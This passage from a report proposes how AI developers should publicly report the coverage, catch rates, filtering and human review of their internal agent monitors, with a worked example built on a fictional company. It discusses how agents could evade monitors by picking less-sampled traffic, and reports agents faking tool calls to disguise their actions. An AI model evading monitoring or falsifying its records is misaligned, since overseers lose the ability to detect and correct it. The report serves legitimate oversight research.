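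| METR on the pace of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |

METR acknowledges that in its pilot it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It explains that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. Platforms' auditors may soften their findings to keep a client. An evaluator has a similar reason to avoid conflict even if it takes no fee, because it needs the company to give it access again.

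The assessment of Anthropic's research shows how the newer terms work in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the redacted evidence.

That assessment was about the speed of AI research, and Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason would justify far fewer redactions in a report on monitors, because knowing the catch rate of a rival's monitor doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

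### What the companies have done since September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever other companies do. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment on 12 September. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

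Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with several other organisations.

OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its monitors. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise in July and August whose aims included estimating what share of agent activity the company monitored. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

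These pilots vary in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. This work bears directly on how much a monitor can catch. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test how models behave rather than whether monitors detect that behavior.

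Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord. The criticism seems fair, since Apollo Research describes its own access as "scoped". But OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. For readers of a monitoring report, that may be more useful than somewhat wider access under terms the evaluator can't discuss.

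### What the law requires

Charnock and colleagues quote provisions from two US state measures and a European code. None of these provisions requires a developer to report a monitor's coverage or error rate.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Sending the summary to a state agency doesn't by itself inform the public. The summary's contents also depend on what the developer chose to assess, so a developer that had never measured its monitor's catch rate could submit an accurate summary that doesn't include that rate.

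Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the same section of the measure. The audit would cover a monitor's catch rate only if the section's requirements did. Even an explicit requirement may not ensure that auditors check the rate, since X's second auditor listed no check of the error rates that European law requires.

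Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. But testing the model alone gives little information about how well a monitor performs, because that also depends on the sampling, the filters and the people who review its flags.

These rules could still be useful, because evidence from an embedded assessment could go into a developer's SB 53 summaries, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The quarterly reports they propose also match the law's default schedule. But legislators who want comparable figures will have to require them. Judging by the platform rules, the statute should require developers to report coverage and catch rates, and the definitions should go in a template that an agency can revise.

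### The case against publishing everything

Some details of a monitor would help an agent evade it. Suppose a monitor recognises 80% of the harmful actions it reads, and an agent needs only one such action, at the end of a run. The chance of detection is 20% in traffic that the monitor samples at 25%, and 0.16% in traffic sampled at 0.2%. An agent could choose the less-sampled traffic if it knew both rates, but not if it knew only the company-wide average. GovAI's first recommendation, coverage by type of deployment, therefore has a real drawback.

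A reader of OpenAI's March post raised a similar worry about models that know they are being watched and want to avoid it. An OpenAI researcher replied that making monitoring an industry norm was more important. Keeping sampling rates secret may not help, because internal agents can often read a company's code and documents and may find the rates there. Secrecy would then mainly keep the rates from the public. A developer that is still worried could publish its rates a quarter late, after changing them.

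Published material may also enter the training data of later models. The monitor's instructions and the transcripts of synthetic attacks would do the most harm there, while a table of percentages would do little. Agents could learn from the instructions and transcripts what the monitor looks for. Monitors are usually AI models too, so a later monitor might recognise the published attacks from its training and score well on them without being any better at catching new ones.

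Disclosure could also help human attackers. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep a flaw secret until the company fixes it, but a weaker one afterward. METR publicly described the unmonitored subagent calls after Anthropic had corrected the fault, which let other developers check their own systems for the same mistake.

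The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Ranking the two companies by their published catch rates would put Anthropic far ahead, even though the tests covered different kinds of harm and OpenAI had chosen some very difficult ones. If readers judge developers harshly for low catch rates, developers will learn to run easier tests. Charnock and colleagues see a similar problem with voluntary assessments, where companies that take part can face reputational and legal risks that others avoid by refusing.

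Keeping the figures private would not remove this incentive, because a company could still choose to publish its most flattering number, as Facebook did with its proactive rate. It would help more if the evaluator chose the attacks, kept them secret and used similar ones at several companies. That would be a new role for METR, which tried not to invite comparisons between companies in its pilot. It would also help if the law required every large developer to disclose its results, because no company could then hide a bad result by staying silent.

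Most of these objections are to publishing details, so a developer can meet them by giving everything to an evaluator and summary figures to the public. The evaluator would see the attack transcripts, the monitor's instructions, the flagging thresholds and the exact sampling rules. The public would see coverage for broad types of deployment, the share of attacks that remained after each stage, the delays, and enough about the attacks to judge how hard they were, such as their number and which model wrote them.

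The number of agent runs helps readers interpret a monitor's coverage, but it would also give some indication of the developer's computing power, and Anthropic counts such information as commercially sensitive. Reporting each type of traffic as a share of the total would usually be enough. If a monitor samples one type of traffic at 0.2%, readers need to know whether that type makes up 1% or 50% of the total, but not how many million runs it contains.

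Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an evaluator that the company invited in. The evaluator can make that easier by saying where each published figure came from. A catch rate that the evaluator measured with its own attacks deserves more confidence than one it recalculated from the company's test results. If it only copied a figure from the company, readers have no more reason to trust that figure than they did before.

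## A worked monitor report: coverage, error rates and human decisions

A report on an agent monitor can borrow most of its measures from platform moderation, but it can't rely on the same evidence, partly because serious harm is far rarer in agent runs. Facebook estimated that one in 2,000 views in 2021 included hate speech, so a random sample of 2,000 views has a better than even chance of containing some. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's first monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of coding runs. A reviewer who reads 2,000 random agent runs will most likely find nothing serious, whether or not the monitor works.

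Platforms also learn of possible errors from users, who can appeal when their posts are removed and report abusive posts they see. When a monitor misses a harmful run, usually nobody knows there is anything to report. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply about its cybersecurity incidents suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

An agent can sometimes rewrite the record of what it did, unlike people who post banned material, who may try to evade filters but can't change the platform's record of their posts. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands in some transcripts didn't match what the agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, this affected about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed.

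Outsiders can also search a platform for posts that it should have removed, because most posts are public. However, they can see agent transcripts only if the company holding them agrees.

A monitor report therefore has to rely mainly on tests that the developer sets up, and readers need to know how those tests worked. Fernhill is a fictional AI developer, and its figures are invented. It announces that from July to September it monitored 98% of its agents' runs and that its monitor caught 85% of test attacks. It adds that a random check of 3,000 runs the monitor had passed found no harm, and that people reviewed 500 flagged runs and escalated 40. These statements are all true, but they make the monitoring look much better than it is.

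### What the 98% leaves out

Fernhill's agents carried out 10 million runs. The monitor read all 9.8 million coding runs and none of the 200,000 evaluation runs, in which staff test what new models can do.

| Type of run | Runs | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, without sensitive access | 9,500,000 | 100% |
| Coding, with access to production or training systems | 300,000 | 100% |
| Evaluation, in a sealed environment | 160,000 | 0% |
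| Evaluation, with a route to the internet | 40,000 | 0% |
| All runs | 10,000,000 | 98% |

There are too few evaluation runs to affect the total much, although OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in runs of this kind. The gap is easier to see when runs are grouped by access. Fernhill monitored 88% of the 340,000 runs that could reach production systems, training systems or the internet.

Fernhill could report 100% coverage by leaving the evaluation runs out of the table. The report therefore needs a full inventory of the systems that agents run on, including those with no monitor, and a count of runs from a source that the monitoring team doesn't control.

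Vague wording can also hide gaps. Anthropic says it now monitors "most other forms" of internal agent use, but without a total, readers can't work out what percentage that is or which forms remain unmonitored.

Even in the rows at 100%, the monitor may not have read everything the agents did. Fernhill draws 2,000 random entries from its servers' own logs of coding agents' actions and looks for each one in the transcripts. It can't find 80 of them, so the transcripts are missing about 4% of the coding agents' actions and the monitor read about 96%. The staff should also compare the content of the entries they do find, because a faked tool call leaves an entry in the transcript with a different command from the one the server received.

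A monitor can also fail to read a run it receives. When METR tested AI models as monitors, some transcripts were too long for a model to process, and METR gave these failures a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1 and less than 4% for the other models. METR disclosed this and plans to split long transcripts into parts.

In a live system, the same rule would make each failure look like a harmless run. The failures would also be concentrated in long runs, where an agent has the most opportunities to do harm.

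Developers may not think to publish such failures. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions that an automated scan for incentives to seek power failed to run on 4% of training environments. Anthropic told METR this in private correspondence. Anthropic had also done a basic human check, which suggested that the unscanned environments were no more worrying than the rest, and this removed much of METR's uncertainty. Fernhill should publish the number of failed reads, which was zero this quarter, and what it did about any that occurred.

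### What the monitor can see

The catch rate also depends on the evidence the monitor gets. In METR's tests with GPT-5 as the agent, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. GPT-5 did an ordinary software task while secretly doing a second one, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitor had to judge from the transcript whether GPT-5 was doing anything besides the first task.

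For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR suggests this may be because the monitors saw only summaries of the model's reasoning, or because they already caught that model most of the time. Fernhill should therefore state, for each agent model, whether the monitor reads the full reasoning, a summary or none of it. Fernhill's monitor reads the full reasoning.

The report should also disclose any training that could have made the model's reasoning less honest. Charnock and colleagues describe a technical error at Anthropic that, in 8% of training episodes, made a model's rewards depend partly on its private reasoning. Training of this kind can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful.

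Even with the same access, Fernhill's monitor is unlikely to match METR's 80% catch rate, because its threshold is stricter and a stricter threshold catches less harm. METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of harmless runs, which would produce about 490,000 flags a quarter at Fernhill. Fernhill's monitor flags 20,000 runs, or 0.2% of those it reads. Reports should therefore give the share of runs flagged alongside the catch rate.

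Setting the threshold takes a lot of data too. METR had 120 harmless runs, so the threshold for a 5% false positive rate depended on only about six of them. In the worst cases, this uncertainty helped widen the 95% confidence interval to about 50 percentage points. A developer would need about 3,000 harmless runs to have six above the threshold for a 0.2% false positive rate.

### From 85% to 51%

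Fernhill hid 400 synthetic attacks in its coding traffic and followed each one through the pipeline.

| Stage | Attacks left | Share of all 400 | Share of attacks that reached this stage | Lost here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the run | 340 | 85% | 85% | 60 |
| Filters pass the flag to a person | 240 | 60% | 71% | 100 |
| Reviewer escalates the run | 204 | 51% | 85% | 36 |

The announced 85% comes from the first row, but the end-to-end catch rate is 51%. The filters lose more attacks than the monitor and the reviewers combined, so Fernhill would gain more from fixing them than from buying a better monitor. Fernhill needs counts at every stage to know this.

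For a catch rate *r* measured on *n* attacks, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.51 and *n* = 400, this gives 51% plus or minus about 5 points. The margin is wider for smaller groups of attacks. If Fernhill tested eight kinds of harm with 50 attacks each, a rate near 51% for one kind would have a margin of about 14 points. Fernhill should still publish the breakdown, with the number of attacks in each group, because a monitor can be good at catching one kind of harm and bad at another.

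The 51% applies only to coding runs. Pistillo and colleagues want testers to place attacks across all agent activity, so that gaps in coverage count as misses. This is sensible, but a single combined rate could mislead. If Fernhill had hidden another 100 attacks in its evaluation runs, it would have missed all of them, and the combined rate would be 204 out of 500, or 41%. With 400 extra attacks, the rate would be about 26%, even though the monitoring was the same. Fernhill should report 51% for coding and 0% for evaluations.

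Measured miss rates depend on how the testers choose their attacks, so the report should explain the selection.

Fernhill must also keep the synthetic attacks it uses as tests out of its counts of real activity. Its 20,000 flags, 500 reviews and 40 escalations exclude them. If they were included, more than four-fifths of its escalations would be tests.

### Checking the runs that the monitor passed

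Synthetic attacks can contain only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of. To look for other kinds, Fernhill's staff read a random sample of 3,000 coding runs from the 9.78 million that the monitor had checked and not flagged. They found no harm in the sample.

Finding no harm in the sample doesn't mean that there was none in the rest. If a share *p* of the unflagged runs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

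(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is very close to e^(−*pn*). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3, and the upper bound is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 runs the bound is 0.1%, so as many as 9,800 of the 9.78 million unflagged runs could be harmful. The bound also assumes that the staff recognise every harmful run they read. If they would recognise only 85% of them, the upper limit rises to about 11,500 runs.

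The other figures suggest a much smaller number. If all 40 escalations were right and the 51% catch rate holds for real harm, there were about 78 harmful coding runs, and the monitor failed to flag about 12 of them. But the random check can't confirm this. To bring its upper bound down to 12 runs, staff would have to read about 2.4 million runs without finding any harm. Based on the check alone, Fernhill's 40 escalations could be less than 1% of all harmful runs.

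Random checks are better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If 1% of the unflagged runs contained milder misbehaviour, such as an agent exaggerating what it had achieved, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such runs.

Verifying only the flagged runs would be worse. Fernhill would then know of only the 40 harmful runs that the monitor had flagged, and could report a recall of 100%. This error is called verification bias, and Facebook's proactive rate has the same flaw.

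### Reading more of the riskier runs

Reading runs at random is inefficient because nearly all of them are harmless. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a defect rate, but the estimate is very noisy when defects are rare. The alternative is to read more of the runs that look risky and weight the results, as with platforms' test sets.

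*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that platforms use a classifier to sort the comments still visible into groups, then have people label a random sample from each. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgement on every sampled comment.

Suppose Fernhill had divided its 3,000 readings between two groups of runs, the 80,000 that scored just below the monitor's threshold and the remaining 9.7 million.

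| Group | Runs | Read | Harmful | Runs that each one read represents | Estimated harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| All other unflagged runs | 9,700,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,700 | 0, but possibly up to 29,000 |

Without weights, 4 harmful runs out of 3,000 would give an estimate of about 13,000 in total. The weighted estimate is 160, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45 to 410 for the riskier group. The weighted estimate is far higher than the 12 misses estimated from the synthetic attacks, so those attacks were probably easier to catch than real harm. A purely random sample of 3,000 runs would probably have contained none of these cases.

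The last row shows the disadvantage: Fernhill's upper bound for the ordinary-looking runs tripled because it read fewer of them. An agent that hides its conduct well would get a low score, so its runs would fall in this group. Fernhill should therefore use some of its readings on a random sample of all unflagged runs, and publish the size of each group along with the number of runs it read.

Risk-weighted sampling doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of automated scanners that look for problems in agent transcripts. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of the scanners' recall had wide confidence intervals.

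Other methods are good at finding harm but can't measure how common it is. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that picks out varied actions that are more common in one group of agent runs than in others. On three test collections, a reviewer using it reached the first confirmed problem within four actions. But the tool selects actions because they are unusual, and each action's chance of being selected is unknown, so nobody can weight its finds to estimate the total number of problems. Fernhill could report the problems found this way as a separate count.

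### What the reviewers decided

The monitor flagged 20,000 real runs. Automated filters dropped 19,500 of the flags. Human reviewers at Fernhill read the other 500 runs, dismissing 460 and escalating 40.

Each dismissal overrides a flag, so Fernhill's override rate for flags is 460 out of 500, or 92%. People can also override in the other direction, by finding harm in a run that the monitor passed or restoring a flag that a filter dropped. Fernhill had no overrides of this kind in its random check of 3,000 runs. The two rates need separate denominators, because nobody can find a missed run by reading only flagged ones.

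The report should also list the 19,500 dropped flags on their own line, since no person decided to drop them. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting flags that AI closes separately from those that people review, with their share of the total and the time they took. Otherwise Fernhill could claim to have resolved all 20,000 flags when people had reviewed only 2.5% of them.

These dropped flags would be a good place to look for missed harm, because the filters dropped 100 of the synthetic attacks. If staff read a random 1,000 of the dropped flags and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 60 harmful runs. The check of unflagged runs took three times as much reading, and its upper bound was 9,800 harmful runs.

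A low override rate can mean that the monitor is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The table compares two hypothetical teams that each review 500 flagged runs and dismiss 25.

| | Good monitor, attentive reviewers | Poor monitor, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs among the 500 | 25 | 250 |
| Runs dismissed, all of them harmless | 25 | 25 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
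| Harmless runs escalated by mistake | 0 | 225 |

At Fernhill, inattention would probably raise the override rate rather than lower it. More than nine in ten flagged runs appear to be false alarms, so a tired reviewer could dismiss every flag and usually be right. A 92% override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a 5% one.

Test cases with known answers can separate the two explanations. Pistillo and colleagues give precedents from other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and US clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose correct results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples. Fernhill's reviewers escalated 204 of the 240 synthetic attacks that reached them, or 85%. If they had been dismissing everything out of habit, that figure would be close to zero.

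Harmless test cases are also necessary, because a reviewer who escalated every run would have a perfect score on the attacks. Fernhill should also publish how the 40 real escalations ended, because an escalation is only one person's judgement. If further investigation confirmed 30 of them, the estimated number of harmful coding runs would fall from 78 to about 59.

The 85% is probably too high. Reviewers read 740 transcripts, including the tests, and about a third contained a planted attack. They would have come across something harmful in nearly two of every five transcripts, compared with at most a few in every 50 during ordinary work. People look more carefully when they keep finding problems. Fernhill could plant fewer attacks each quarter and combine the results over a year, though the pipeline may change in that time.

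Agreement between reviewers also needs careful reporting. Suppose two people independently review the same 100 flagged runs. Both dismiss 89, both escalate 5, and they disagree about the other 6. They agree on 94% of the runs, but most of that agreement is about obvious false alarms. Of the 11 runs that at least one reviewer escalates, they agree on only 5. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

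The report should give this figure for the disputed runs and state whether one reviewer's decision is enough to escalate. If Fernhill requires both reviewers to agree to escalate, it will respond to 5 of these runs instead of 11.

Review times can look short simply because the slow cases aren't finished. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, but that doesn't show how long it took to fix the problem. Fernhill reports a median of two days from the agent's action to the review, nine days for the slowest tenth, and no flags still waiting at the end of the quarter.

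The number of runs waiting for review matters most in an emergency. Fernhill's reviewers read about 38 real runs a week, so an extra 1,000 from an incident would take them about six months to clear. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to review at 50 a week, although they acknowledge that reviewers could speed up. They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in review times as a warning sign.

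Fernhill should also publish how long reviewers spend on each run. A median of 40 seconds on transcripts with hundreds of actions would suggest that the reviewers aren't reading them properly.

### Versions, dates and corrections

Fernhill replaced its monitor on 15 August and ran its synthetic attacks in September. The 51% result from those attacks therefore applies only to the newer monitor, while the 20,000 flags came from both monitors. The report has to give the monitor version and dates for each figure, along with any changes to the filters or the monitor's instructions. Otherwise readers will assume that the September result applied to the whole quarter.

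Published figures also need a record of corrections. METR's comparison of monitors with and without access to GPT-5's reasoning has had three sets of results:

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| Corrected 27 January 2026 | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
| Corrected 23 July 2026 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |

METR listed each change with its date and the old figures, so readers can see that the estimated benefit of reasoning fell by half in July. But the summary at the top of the page still gives an increase of more than 50 points. A developer that corrects a figure should check every place where it appears, including summaries.

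A correction should also state any change in what a result covers, as Anthropic's changelog of April 2026 did.

The table brings together the fields in Fernhill's report. An evaluator with access to the company could hold the more sensitive details behind them.

| Field | Unit and denominator | Fernhill's entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitored runs out of all runs, by use and access | Coding 9.8 of 9.8 million; evaluations 0 of 200,000 | A high total hides an unmonitored category |
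| Missing records | Log entries absent from transcripts, out of entries checked | 80 of 2,000 | Actions that no monitor saw count as covered |
| Failed reads | Runs not fully read, out of runs sent to the monitor | 0 of 9.8 million | Failures count as harmless runs |
| Monitor's evidence | Full reasoning, summary or none, for each agent model | Full reasoning | Readers compare monitors that saw different things |
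| Flag rate | Flagged runs out of runs read | 20,000 of 9.8 million | A looser threshold looks like a better monitor |
| Attacks caught | Attacks left after each stage, out of all attacks | 340, 240 and 204 of 400 | The first stage passes for the whole pipeline |
| Unflagged runs | Harmful runs out of runs read, with sampling method and upper bound | 0 of 3,000 at random; bound 0.1% | Nobody counts unknown misses |
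| Dropped flags | Flags closed by filters, out of all flags | 19,500 of 20,000 | Automated decisions pass for human review |
| Human decisions | Dismissals and escalations out of runs reviewed | 460 and 40 of 500 | Flags pass for confirmed harm |
| Missed harm found by people | Harmful runs found, out of unflagged runs checked | 0 of 3,000 | Overrides in opposite directions share one rate |
| Reviewer accuracy | Correct decisions out of known test cases, harmful and harmless separately | 204 of 240 harmful; harmless not yet tested | Inattention looks like agreement |
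| Reviewer agreement | Runs both reviewers escalated, out of runs either escalated | 5 of 11 | Easy cases hide disputes |
| Review time | Days from action to review; flags still waiting | Median 2, slowest tenth 9 or more; none waiting | Unfinished cases disappear from the average |
| Versions and dates | Version, test date and period for each figure | July to September; new monitor 15 August; attacks in September | An old result describes a new system, or the reverse |
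| Corrections | Old figure, new figure, reason and date | None yet | Readers keep using a wrong figure |
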